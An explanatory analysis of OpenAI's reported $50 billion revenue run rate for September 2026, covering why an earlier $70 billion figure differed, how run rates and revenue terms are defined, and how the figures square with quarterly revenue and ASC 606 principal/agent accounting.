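# OpenAI's $50 billion revenue run rate of October 2026 and how to read it

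## What OpenAI told investors in October 2026

On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times (FT) reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was just under $50 billion at the end of September. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to twelve months. Nine days earlier *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a story on the news site Axios, had put the figure at almost $70 billion, and other outlets had repeated it. The gap of about $20 billion was as large as OpenAI's entire annualized revenue at the start of the year.

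The $50 billion and $70 billion figures both describe September, so the lower one doesn't mean that sales fell. The $70 billion figure seems to have come from an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way its rival Anthropic counts its own. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI gave out that figure. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, the FT traced it to OpenAI's own investors, while The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes it to the company.

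Several newsrooms soon got the new figure from their own sources. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors an annualized revenue figure of almost $50 billion for September, according to the Reuters story KSL published as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. The technology publication The Information reported a similar figure late that evening, according to Dina. Bloomberg's sources put it at about $50 billion the next day, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI预计到2026年底年化收入将达到700亿美元* (2026).

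These confirmations all trace back to what OpenAI told investors. They make it close to certain that the company stated the figure, but they don't establish whether an auditor would arrive at the same one.

### The investor presentation

Company officials gave the $50 billion figure in a presentation, according to an unnamed person cited in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). The person said it was a net figure, which leaves out the share that partners such as cloud companies keep when they sell OpenAI's models. OpenAI also said that its run rate grew 77% in the third quarter (July to September), and that the part from enterprise customers (businesses and other organisations) grew 107%. In the same round of funding talks, it forecast a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of the year. That target has looked harder to reach since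 December, when Forlini (2026) wrote of stalled growth in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

The 77% is growth within one quarter, not over a year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) puts the run rate at $13 billion in August 2025. Growth of 77% from there would have brought it to about $23 billion, less than half of what OpenAI told investors. The actual increase over those thirteen months was almost fourfold. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, also gives growth within the same quarter, with the run rate up 35% "quarter to date" in mid-August and the enterprise part up 50%.

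The growth rates can also be used to calculate figures that OpenAI did not state. If the run rate reached $50 billion after growing 77%, it was about $28 billion at the end of June. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reported that over the summer OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue. If enterprise made up at most half of revenue when the quarter began and at least half when it ended, its share started between 43% and 50% and finished between 50% and 58%. Everything else OpenAI sells must then have grown by roughly half in three months. (This assumes that both growth rates use the same net measure, which seems likely, though nobody has said so.) Consumer revenue was therefore also growing fast, but more slowly than enterprise revenue. Mills had similarly reported in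 September that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025.

Mills' growth rates were close to those in the presentation, at more than 70% overall and more than 100% for sales to businesses, though the two accounts differed on how big OpenAI was.

### How OpenAI earns its money

OpenAI sells access to AI models, the programs behind ChatGPT. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. In March the company counted more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, figures repeated in Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. Software developers pay to connect their own products to the models through an application programming interface (API), and the price generally depends on how much text the models read and write. Organisations sign contracts for business versions of ChatGPT and for newer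 products. These include Codex, a tool that writes software, and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, both of which Friar credited with the summer's growth (Quartz, 2026). By mid-August OpenAI's coding and work products had 20 million weekly users, according to Sacra. The company also sells advertising and, more recently, cybersecurity products.

Consumers accounted for 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of the year, Friar told the shareholders, and business revenue overtook consumer revenue months earlier than the company had forecast. A subscription brings in the same sum every month until the customer cancels, but API revenue depends on use, which can jump when a new model comes out and fall when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. The more of OpenAI's revenue depends on use, the less reliably a run rate based on one good month predicts revenue over the next eleven.

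### The terms

Press reports on AI companies use several measures of revenue, often without saying which. The examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue (run rate) | Revenue of a recent short period scaled up to twelve months | Sales of $4 million in September, times 12: $48 million |
| Annual recurring revenue (ARR) | Strictly, the yearly value of subscriptions in force | 10,000 subscribers at $20 a month: $2.4 million, whatever else the firm sells |
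| Recorded revenue | Revenue that a firm books for a past period under US accounting rules (GAAP) | Sales of $3 million, $3.5 million and $4 million in three months: $10.5 million for the quarter |
| Gross revenue | All that the customer pays | A customer pays a cloud company $100 to use the firm's model: $100 |
| Net revenue | The part the developer keeps after the partner's share | The cloud company keeps $20 of that $100: $80 |

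If the $50 billion figure is one month's sales multiplied by twelve, OpenAI took in about $4.2 billion that month, and the $70 billion figure would have meant about $5.8 billion. Reuters gives OpenAI's revenue for the whole second quarter as $6.7 billion. Because the company is growing so fast, it took in far less than $50 billion in the year to September. It may well take in more than that over the next year if the growth lasts. Analysts quoted in the Reuters story that KSL carried consider run rates sometimes misleading, though they are popular among fast-growing startups.

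The reports are also imprecise about which short period OpenAI scaled up to a year. Reuters wrote of annualized revenue "for September", while the FT referred to the end of September. The distinction matters because OpenAI was growing so fast. Growth of 77% in three months is about 21% a month, and if that growth was smooth, a run rate from the last days of September would be about a tenth higher than one from the month as a whole. On a figure of $50 billion, that is a difference of some $5 billion.

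The term "ARR", short for annual recurring revenue, is also ambiguous. Strictly, it covers only subscriptions, so it would leave out most API sales and all advertising, but the press and people in the industry often use it for any annualized revenue. Mills uses "annual recurring revenue" in the headline and "annualized revenue run rate" a few lines later for the same $70 billion. According to a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed and Quartz summarized, Friar told staff in late July that annualized recurring revenue in July had already exceeded the total for the second quarter. Taken literally, this is no achievement, because twelve months at July's pace would exceed three months of spring revenue even if sales had halved. Friar may have meant that July alone added more to the run rate than the whole second quarter had, but the published wording doesn't settle this.

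A company can also choose what goes into its run rate. The $10 billion figure OpenAI announced in June 2025 left out licensing revenue, according to CTech's *OpenAI surges to $10B revenue run rate, cementing AI market dominance*. GAAP limits this choice for recorded revenue, but two companies can still book similar sales differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) describes a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, according to the accounting professor Francine McKenna. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, and both companies comply with GAAP.

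### What is public and what is not

OpenAI is a private company and publishes no accounts. A stock market listing would force it to disclose audited accounts, but at the end of September it had no confirmed listing date, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public, is dated 26 October. Readers can therefore consult a filing for Anthropic, but for OpenAI they have only what the company chooses to announce and what other people pass on.

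Only a minority of the figures come from OpenAI's announcements. In March OpenAI said it was generating $2 billion a month, or about $24 billion a year at that pace. Most other figures come from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters, or from documents those sources had seen. The news that enterprise sales had overtaken consumer sales came from a person at a shareholder meeting. Friar's comments about July came from an internal staff meeting. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg on the October figures and did not respond to Reuters.

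US securities law forbids even private companies to mislead people they are selling shares to, so a number in a funding presentation deserves more trust than a remark meant to encourage staff. That is a good reason to prefer the $50 billion to most earlier figures, but press reports can still get details wrong, because a number can lose its definition or date as it is passed along. In its story on the shareholder meeting, for instance, The Next Web gave a run rate of $40 billion and called it roughly double the level of a year before. It was about triple Epoch AI's figure of $13 billion for August 2025. Double would fit the $20 billion at which OpenAI ended 2025, so perhaps someone confused "a year ago" with "the start of the year". Readers could easily look up the right number if OpenAI were a listed company.

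### Why the figure mattered

OpenAI was raising money when the FT's report appeared, and both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Investors commonly price young companies as a multiple of their sales. At the same multiple, OpenAI would be worth 40% more with sales of $70 billion than with sales of $50 billion. A careful investor would apply different multiples to gross and net figures, but in the last days of September the public did not know which figure was which.

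The number also mattered to people who had no prospect of buying OpenAI shares. Investors use the revenue of such companies to gauge demand for advanced AI models, as Rao (2026) observed the following day in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*. Chipmakers and cloud companies have built up capacity because they expect customers to spend very large sums on AI, and much of that spending first appears as revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic. Oracle, for example, which rents out data centres, has contracts directly with OpenAI worth billions of dollars. According to Wheatley, many investors had already been asking whether demand could justify the prices of OpenAI and Anthropic. The FT report helped send the Nasdaq index down 1.25% that day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

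Even when everyone agrees on how to count it, revenue is an imperfect gauge of demand because it depends on both how much customers use and the price they pay. Over the summer, prices for leading US models fell by almost a quarter from their mid-July level, according to an index that Webull cites. After a price cut that large, a company has to sell about a third more to take in the same money.

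## Where the $70 billion figure came from

It is fairly clear that the leaked $70 billion figure is for late September, but press accounts conflict on who gave it, to whom and on what basis. Someone may have worked it out from a smaller figure that dates from six weeks earlier.

### The $40 billion of August

On 13 August Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, about twice its level at the end of 2025. The Information reported the same figure as of mid-August. According to 鲍's summary on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman had told staff in an internal note that the run rate rose by more than 20% in July. Trade outlets soon repeated the $40 billion figure, including PYMNTS in *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026).

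According to Dina, a person with knowledge of the figure later told The Information that it included revenue OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The figure was a run rate for August, but OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April, when the two companies changed their agreement.

There may be an innocent reason for adding the Azure money to the August figure. OpenAI was still receiving that money at the end of 2025, when its run rate was $21.4 billion, and at the end of February, when it was $25 billion. (Both figures come from The Information, as cited in The Standard's *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports*.) A fair growth rate from those dates to August requires either removing the Azure money from the old figures or adding it to the new one. Adding it gives a sound growth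 rate but overstates OpenAI's actual run rate in August. Nobody has confirmed that this was the reason.

The Microsoft part was probably a few billion dollars. OpenAI's October document put the run rate at about $30 billion at the end of July, compared with roughly $40 billion in earlier reports, according to press accounts relayed by 鲍 in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*. Part of the difference arises because the $40 billion was for mid-August. If the run rate climbed smoothly from $30 billion at the end of July to $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $34 billion in mid-August, which leaves some $6 billion of the $40 billion for Microsoft. The presentation's 77% growth gives a different estimate, because it implies a run rate of $28 billion at the end of June. According to Sacra's profile, the run rate was up 35% by mid-August, which would make it $38 billion and leave only $2 billion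 for Microsoft. Both are rough calculations from rounded numbers.

The $30 billion figure for the end of July is doubtful. A rise from $28 billion to $30 billion would mean revenue grew about 6% in July, but Brockman had told staff it grew more than 20%. 鲍 also describes the 77% as growth over a year, though it was growth within one quarter, so the date given for the $30 billion may also be wrong. The figure would fit the end of June better.

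### What Axios reported on 29 September

The Axios story attributed its figure of almost $70 billion to "sources familiar with the financials", who could be employees, bankers, existing shareholders or people who had heard a funding pitch. The story didn't specify whether the figure counted partner sales in full. It did mention Anthropic's annualized total of about $65 billion for July, so readers would naturally have compared the two.

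The figure of almost $70 billion didn't fit the reports from August. If OpenAI's run rate had reached that level by growing a little over 70% since the start of July, it must have started at about $41 billion. But Bloomberg reported in mid-August that it had only just passed $40 billion, after growing by more than a fifth in July. Dividing $40 billion by 1.2 gives about $33 billion for the start of July, or less if growth continued into August. Growth of a little over 70% from $33 billion gives about $57 billion. Either Axios's sources were counting revenue that Bloomberg's sources had left out, or one of the numbers was wrong.

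The growth rates in the Axios story held up much better than the total, since OpenAI's presentation later gave similar rates. Axios's sources evidently had real information about OpenAI's growth. The dollar total may have reached them by a different route or been calculated on a different basis.

### The conflicting accounts

After the FT published the lower figure on 8 October, several newsrooms offered explanations for the higher one. Dina's article collects those from the FT, CNN and The Information.

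| Account | Who produced the figure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, carried by KSL | OpenAI indicated it to investors at a separate event | Mainly an attempt at a direct comparison with Anthropic |
| FT, relayed by Dina | OpenAI's own investors | Attempts at a direct comparison with Anthropic |
| CNN, relayed by Dina | Not OpenAI | – |
| Mills, 8 October | Not stated; the figure rested on "information shared with investors" | A gross-up by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a comparable number |
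| Wheatley | Not stated | $68 billion, including partners' gross revenue |
| The Information, relayed by Dina | One unnamed investor | An estimate, made after Sarah Friar said the run rate had grown 70% since the end of June |

The reports disagree most about whether the $70 billion figure came from OpenAI. Reuters said it did, while the FT, CNN's source and The Information's source all indicated that it came from somewhere else.

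Reuters based its statement that OpenAI indicated the figure at an investor event on earlier reports by Reuters and other media. Its explanation about Anthropic came from the person who spoke to Reuters on 8 October. "Indicated" is also vague. If Friar told a room of investors that the run rate had grown 70%, and they had all read about the $40 billion in August, some might have left believing that OpenAI had indicated a figure close to $70 billion, though Friar had given only a percentage. In that case, Reuters and The Information would be describing the same event. Alternatively, someone from OpenAI may have said "almost $70 billion" aloud. CNN's source was familiar with the documents, but documents don't include everything people say in a meeting.

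Reuters, the FT and Axios all mention the comparison with Anthropic, but their reports may not be independent confirmations. On the same day, the FT wrote of attempts "to produce a direct comparison", Reuters used almost the same words for what its source said, and Mills wrote of "a more direct comparison". The reporters may have spoken to the same person, or to several people repeating one agreed explanation. The sources may also have had their own interests. OpenAI would not want investors to think it had given them an inflated number, and an investor would rather admit to an accounting adjustment than to an arithmetic mistake.

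The Information reported that OpenAI did not dispute the earlier figures, but its silence is compatible with every account in the table. OpenAI may have given out the $70 billion figure itself, or thought it defensible if partner sales count in full. It may also have left a leaked number alone, as companies often do, and it had particular reasons to. It had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and lawyers usually tell companies in that position to say little in public about their finances. It was also negotiating a funding round, in which a flattering number in the press did it no obvious harm.

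### 40 × 1.7

The Information's account is the only one with enough detail to suggest a calculation. Friar had put the run rate's growth over the third quarter at 70%. The latest total in the press was the $40 billion of August. Multiplying the two gives

40 × 1.7 = 68,

or $68 billion. This fits Axios's "almost $70 billion", and it is exactly the earlier figure that Wheatley gives. (Wheatley dates the $68 billion to two months before the FT report, but the total that newsrooms were reporting in August was $40 billion.) The multiplication is a reconstruction. The investor is not on record as having done it.

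If the investor did calculate it this way, the result contains two errors. First, Friar's 70% growth is measured from the end of June, but the $40 billion is from mid-August, when OpenAI had already achieved a good part of that growth. Multiplying them counts the growth of July and early August twice. Second, the $40 billion included the old Microsoft revenue, which the $50 billion presumably leaves out.

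Working back from mid-August to the end of June before applying the 70% corrects the first error. The calculation below does this twice, once with Brockman's figure for July and once with the 35% in Sacra's profile. It assumes that those growth rates apply to the same kind of revenue as the $40 billion.

| Starting level | How it is derived | After growth of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | The August figure, unadjusted | $68 billion |
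| About $33 billion | The August figure with July's 20% growth removed | About $57 billion |
| About $30 billion | The August figure with the 35% growth to mid-August removed | About $50 billion |

The second row is probably too high, because it still includes any growth during the first half of August. In the third row the whole gap disappears without any change in which sales count, but the inputs are rough. "Above $40 billion" could mean $42 billion, which would raise that row's result to about $53 billion. Mixing up the dates could therefore account for more than half of the gap, and perhaps nearly all of it.

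This doesn't prove that anyone made the mistake. Round numbers combine easily into other round numbers, and adding 40% to $50 billion for partner sales also gives $70 billion. The match depends on the growth rate too, because with the 77% from OpenAI's presentation the product is about $71 billion, which is more than "almost $70 billion". The investor could plausibly have used 70%, though. Axios published on 29 September, a day before the quarter ended. If its figure came from Friar's statement, Friar must have spoken before the final numbers were in, and 70% was partly a forecast or a cautious rounding.

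The best evidence for this account is the starting level implied by the Axios story. Its total and growth rate put OpenAI at about $41 billion at the start of July, close to the figure that other newsrooms had reported for mid-August. If someone multiplied the August figure by 1.7, the two had to match. If someone instead added up partner sales properly, OpenAI's gross run rate in June matched the differently measured run rate that the press reported six weeks later only by coincidence. Such coincidences do occur, particularly with rounded figures, but the match is still some evidence against the gross-up.

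The Information's account doesn't explain how one investor's estimate reached Axios as a figure from several "sources", or why so many people were talking about Anthropic's accounting on 8 October. If the error was only a mix-up over dates, it had little to do with accounting.

### The gross-up explanation

A gross-up restates a company's net revenue as if the company had counted everything that customers paid its partners. Mills reported that the $70 billion figure was an attempt at this, and the source in Wheatley's article gave the same explanation for the gap. If they are right, neither figure was a mistake, because OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's.

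This accounts for the direction of the gap and the repeated mentions of Anthropic. It also fits the similar growth rates in the Axios story and the presentation, provided that partner sales grew about as fast as the rest of the business. Current and prospective OpenAI investors also had good reason to ask how much of Anthropic's lead came from its way of counting. Anthropic had reached $65 billion in July, so $50 billion for OpenAI in September looks clearly behind, while $70 billion looks like a close race.

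The main weakness of this explanation is the size of the adjustment it requires. The partners would have had to keep $18 billion to $20 billion a year that OpenAI's own figure leaves out, so whether the explanation is right depends on how much they sell.

A careful gross-up requires knowing what customers paid Microsoft and any other partners for OpenAI's models. Microsoft certainly knows this and OpenAI may, but an outside investor would be unlikely to have the number unless one of them supplied it. A careful gross-up would therefore suggest that OpenAI helped, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by CNN's source that the figure did not come from the company. If investors worked alone, as the FT's account suggests, they probably made a rough estimate from whatever figures they could find.

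One such figure was the $40 billion. An investor who wanted a number to compare with Anthropic's might have chosen it knowing that it included Microsoft-related revenue, and then applied Friar's 70%. Several accounts could then be true together, because the result would be one investor's estimate, an attempt at a comparison with Anthropic, and a figure that included some revenue from a partner. It would still not be a real gross-up, because the Azure money in the August figure was what OpenAI used to receive from Microsoft, while Anthropic's method would count everything the customer paid. No source has given this explanation, and a proper gross-up done with OpenAI's own data remains possible.

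If the $70 billion is a sound gross-up, it is the figure to compare with Anthropic's run rate, rather than the $50 billion. If it came from multiplying an August total by growth since June, it doesn't measure OpenAI's revenue on any basis, and comparing it with Anthropic's figure would mislead. Until someone produces the investor's calculation or a record of what Friar told investors, it is safer not to use the $70 billion as a September figure. A prospectus from OpenAI might help test the gross-up by showing how large its partner sales were, but it is unlikely to record who calculated the figure in September.

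## Checking the run rate against recorded revenue

On 10 November 2026, a month after the FT's report, OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. A run rate of $50 billion at the end of September fits that figure to within about 5%, but a run rate of $70 billion doesn't fit unless it includes sales not recorded as revenue.

### Ways to annualize revenue

To calculate a run rate, a company chooses a period and scales its revenue up to a year. Forlini notes that the period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day. The choice hardly matters if sales are flat, but if they are growing fast, a later and shorter period gives a higher result.

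A hypothetical company's sales grow 20% a month, from $10 million in July to $12 million in August and $14.4 million in September. Of the September sales, $7 million comes from customers who pay for what they use, and the rest comes from subscriptions. On 30 September, its active subscriptions are worth $8 million a month, and it expects usage sales to average $10 million a month over the coming year.

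| Method | Calculation | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter times 4 | $36.4 million × 4 | $146 million |
| Month times 12 | $14.4 million × 12 | $173 million |
| Last day times 365 | $0.52 million × 365 | $190 million |
| Subscriptions in force plus projected usage | ($8 million + $10 million) × 12 | $216 million |

The highest result is almost 50% above the lowest, for the same company on the same date. If the company grew at this pace all year, its actual sales over the twelve months to September were only about $77 million.

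The last method is the only one that includes a forecast, but there is a reasonable case for it. A subscription sold on 29 September adds almost nothing to September's sales, although the customer will keep paying every month, so counting subscriptions in force is more up to date. Usage isn't under contract, so the company has to estimate it. If this company had assumed that usage would stay at September's $7 million, its run rate would have been $180 million. The other $36 million is usage growth that the company expects but hasn't yet seen.

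### What is known of OpenAI's method

The Wall Street Journal has described OpenAI's run rate as a mix of active subscriptions and projected usage, which seems to match the last row of the table. It is unclear from this description whether OpenAI assumes usage will stay at its latest level or grow, and whether it values subscriptions at the list price or at what customers actually pay. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure, according to Forlini.

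OpenAI can't have calculated its $50 billion run rate by multiplying third-quarter revenue by four, because that quarter's $10 billion would give only $40 billion. It must have used a later and shorter period, a projection, or both. Friar gave both figures in an interview on 10 November, according to 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). The run rate equals $12.5 billion a quarter, which is $2.5 billion more than OpenAI recorded. A company that grows quickly within a quarter will always show a gap of this kind, so the gap doesn't mean that either figure is wrong.

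### The quarterly figures

OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter to $6.7 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), so first-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported the third-quarter total of $10 billion, which was almost 50% higher than the second quarter's. Bloomberg's source gave the same total and said this was nearly three times the figure of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

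Rounding can't have changed the $10 billion revenue figure by much. The Journal saw documents that put the adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, or 109% of revenue. Dividing the loss by 1.09 gives revenue of $10.0 billion, give or take about $0.1 billion.

Friar's remarks about enterprise and consumer revenue also fit. She said enterprise revenue had doubled from the previous quarter, consumer revenue had risen 20%, and each now made up half of the total. If that split applies to the whole third quarter, each brought in $5 billion. Second-quarter revenue would then have been $2.5 billion from enterprise customers and about $4.2 billion from consumers, for a total of $6.7 billion. Enterprise customers' share of revenue would have risen from about 37% in the second quarter to 50% in the third.

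### Testing $50 billion and $70 billion

OpenAI has not published monthly revenue, so this check requires an assumption about how sales changed between June and September. The simplest is that they grew by the same percentage each month. The October presentation implies a run rate of about $28 billion at the end of June, and the run rate was $50 billion at the end of September. If these figures are monthly sales multiplied by twelve, OpenAI took in $2.35 billion in June and $4.17 billion in September, and sales grew 21% a month. Sales for July, August and September would then total about $10.5 billion, compared with the recorded $10 billion.

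The table below compares the run rate with recorded revenue in three cases, in billions of dollars. The second case uses the run rate of about $30 billion that 鲍 reported for the end of July in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*.

| Case | July | August | September | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion after growth of 77% | 2.85 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 10.5 |
| $50 billion, with $30 billion for July | 2.50 | 3.23 | 4.17 | 9.9 |
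| $70 billion after growth of 70% | 4.10 | 4.89 | 5.83 | 14.8 |

The second case comes closest to the recorded figure, but this is weak evidence for it, because the $30 billion is hard to reconcile with the growth that Brockman reported for July.

A better explanation for the extra half a billion dollars in the first case is the period that OpenAI scaled up. If the $50 billion describes the last days of September, the month as a whole brought in less than $4.17 billion. When a run rate climbs smoothly from A to B over a quarter, revenue for that quarter is

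(B − A) / (4 × ln(B/A)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With A at $28.2 billion and B at $50 billion, the result is about $9.5 billion. The recorded $10 billion lies roughly halfway between this and the $10.5 billion in the table, so the check can't settle which period OpenAI used.

The second quarter offers another test, with different inputs. Growth of 18% a quarter is about 5.7% a month. If OpenAI grew steadily at that pace, June accounted for $2.36 billion of the quarter's $6.7 billion. That is $28.3 billion a year, almost exactly the starting level that the October presentation implies. The match is partly luck, since nobody outside the company knows how revenue was spread over the quarter. Still, if the run rate included a lot of revenue missing from the accounts, the two figures would probably not be so close.

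The $70 billion figure does not fit the recorded revenue even if growth was not steady. It would require sales of about $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion of the recorded total for July and August together. That is $2.1 billion a month, less than OpenAI averaged in the second quarter. Revenue would have had to fall over the summer and then almost triple in September, which contradicts Brockman's account of July. The figure also fits the second quarter poorly, because June alone would have had to account for more than half of that quarter's revenue.

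The $70 billion therefore can't be on the same basis as OpenAI's recorded revenue. It could be a sound estimate that counts partner sales in full, as Mills reported, or it could be a mistake. We can't tell which from recorded revenue, because that leaves out the partners' share in either case.

Revenue rose almost 50% from the second quarter to the third, while the run rate rose 77% from the end of June to the end of September. Both figures can be right because the first compares three-month totals and the second compares two points in time. The two rates would be equal if OpenAI had grown at a steady pace since April. They differ because growth was slow in the spring and sped up in the summer, so the quarterly totals have not caught up with the run rate.

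This check can only show whether the run rate is consistent with the quarterly revenue. OpenAI supplied both figures, and no auditor's report on either is public. If the company overstated both by the same proportion, they would still be consistent.

The recorded figures limit how much optimistic usage projections could have added to OpenAI's run rate. If monthly revenue grew steadily from $2.36 billion in June and totaled $10 billion over the third quarter, it reached about $3.9 billion in September. Annualized, that is $47 billion for the month as a whole and about $51 billion for its last days. If OpenAI's $50 billion includes projected usage, the projection seems to have added a few billion dollars at most.

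### OpenAI's earlier run rates

OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and $20 billion at the start of 2026, according to a Reuters story that KSL carried. The figures below include those already mentioned, and only the June 2026 figure is a calculation.

| Date | Annualized revenue | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6 billion | Not stated |
| June 2025 | $10 billion | Leaves out licensing revenue |
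| August 2025 | $13 billion | Not stated |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion to $21.4 billion | Not stated |
| End of February 2026 | $25 billion | Not stated |
| End of June 2026 | About $28 billion | Worked back from the October presentation |
| Mid-August 2026 | More than $40 billion | Includes revenue OpenAI used to receive from Microsoft |
| End of September 2026 | Just under $50 billion | Net of partners' share |

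A growth rate calculated from any two rows may mix different kinds of revenue. The August 2026 figure is the hardest to compare because it includes the Microsoft revenue. Taken at face value, the last three rows suggest growth of more than 40% in about six weeks, then less than 25% in the next six. The Microsoft revenue accounts for part of that apparent slowdown.

The leaked figure of $25 billion for February also looks slightly high. If growth was as steady in the first quarter as in the second, the method that gives $28.3 billion for June gives about $24 billion for March, a month later. That matches OpenAI's own statement in March that it was generating $2 billion a month. The difference is small, and a strong last week of February could explain it.

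OpenAI's growth is so uneven that three months of it are a poor guide to the next three. The run rate rose only about 13% from the end of February to the end of June, then 77% in the next three months. Losing the Azure money around April explains some of the weak spring growth, and The Information described the third quarter as a rebound from a period of slower growth. Projecting the spring trend forward would have put the run rate at about $31 billion by the end of September, while the summer trend would put it at almost $90 billion by the end of December.

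Recorded revenue is well below these figures. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, so the run rate at the end of that year was already about 50% higher than its revenue for the year. Revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was probably between $26 billion and $28 billion. This estimate adds about $22.4 billion for the first three quarters of 2026 to revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025, which presumably fell between the roughly $3.4 billion of the third quarter and the $5.7 billion of the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI has projected about $35 billion for the whole of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Reports published within a few weeks of each other could therefore correctly give OpenAI's revenue as $27 billion, $35 billion or $50 billion.

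### When a good month misleads

The quarterly accounts support the idea that OpenAI took in about $4 billion in September. The run rate multiplies that figure by twelve, so it also assumes that September was a normal month.

Advertising shows how much the season can affect a run rate. In early December Friar said that ChatGPT's advertising business had reached an annualized $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day that fell on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. EconoTimes points out that nobody has verified whether that pace will last. The increase added $1 billion to the run rate, but if it lasted only one week, it brought in about $19 million in extra revenue. Advertising made up only a small part of the run rate in September, perhaps 2% to 4%. But September sales may also be seasonal, since schools and universities reopen and office workers return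 from holiday.

Usage can also jump because of work that customers do only once. Suppose a law firm pays $2 million in September to have a model read its archive. That adds $24 million to a run rate based on that month, and in October the firm may spend nothing. Friar attributed the summer's growth to coding and cybersecurity products and to Dots, OpenAI's platform for business agents, according to 21世纪经济报道. Some of that growth probably came from one-time projects. A company that has moved its old software to a new programming language doesn't need to do it again the next month, though it may well find other work for the models. New releases cause a similar problem, because many customers try a model before deciding whether to keep using it.

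Price cuts are harder to interpret, and OpenAI has made aggressive ones, The Straits Times reported. If the company simply multiplies a month's revenue, the figure already reflects the prices customers paid. But if prices fall late in that month or just after it, the run rate carries the old price forward for a year. If the company instead counts subscriptions at list price, it can overstate revenue from customers who get discounts. A $100-a-month subscription is worth $1,200 a year at list price, but a customer who gets the first six months at half price will pay $900 in the first year, and only if they stay when the discount ends. OpenAI gives eligible state and local agencies in California half off usage and charges them no monthly platform fee per user, EconoTimes reported in December.

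Cancellations matter most for the consumer business, where people can usually leave from one month to the next, while business customers on annual contracts are more secure. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, 54% are left after a year, and over that year the original group pays only about 77% of the revenue implied by its run rate. New subscribers have to make up the rest. Friar said OpenAI had more than 100 million subscribers in November, twice the 50 million or so it had in March, but she gave no cancellation rate. At 5% a month, a company with 100 million subscribers has to sign up 5 million new ones every month to stay the same size.

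## When partner sales count in full

When a customer buys an AI model through a cloud company, the developer may record all, part or none of the price as revenue. The amount depends on an accounting test and on the developer's contract with the cloud company. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft changed in April 2026, and since then counting Microsoft's sales as OpenAI's has been harder to justify.

### The principal and agent test

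The test is part of ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue from customers, and applies when one firm sells something that another helps to provide. A guide from the audit firm PwC explains it from the middleman's point of view. A middleman that controls the product before the customer gets it is the principal, and records the full price as revenue and whatever it passes on to the supplier as an expense. A middleman that only arranges the sale is an agent, and records just the part it keeps as revenue.

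The accountant first identifies what the seller has promised the customer. A cloud company, for example, might sell a hospital access to a language model alone, or a records assistant that combines the model with the company's own storage and security software. A company that combines other firms' services into one product is the principal for all of it. Accountants test each distinct product in a contract separately, according to Deloitte's *10.1 General Considerations*, so the same cloud company can be the principal for the assistant and an agent for plain access to the model.

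The accountant then asks who controls the product just before the customer gets it. Control means the ability to direct the use of an asset and obtain substantially all of its remaining benefits. This is fairly easy to judge for a book in a warehouse, but access to a model isn't a physical good, so the judgment depends mostly on contract terms, such as whether the cloud company can decide for itself whom to serve.

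If control is still unclear, ASC 606 gives three indicators that a company is the principal:

- It is mainly responsible for delivering the product. The evidence includes who has the contract with the customer and whom the customer calls when something goes wrong.
- It bears inventory risk, so it loses money if it can't sell what it has bought. This seldom matters for services, but a company that commits to pay for a service before finding buyers does take such a risk.
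- It sets the price. A company that earns a fixed percentage of each sale looks more like an agent.

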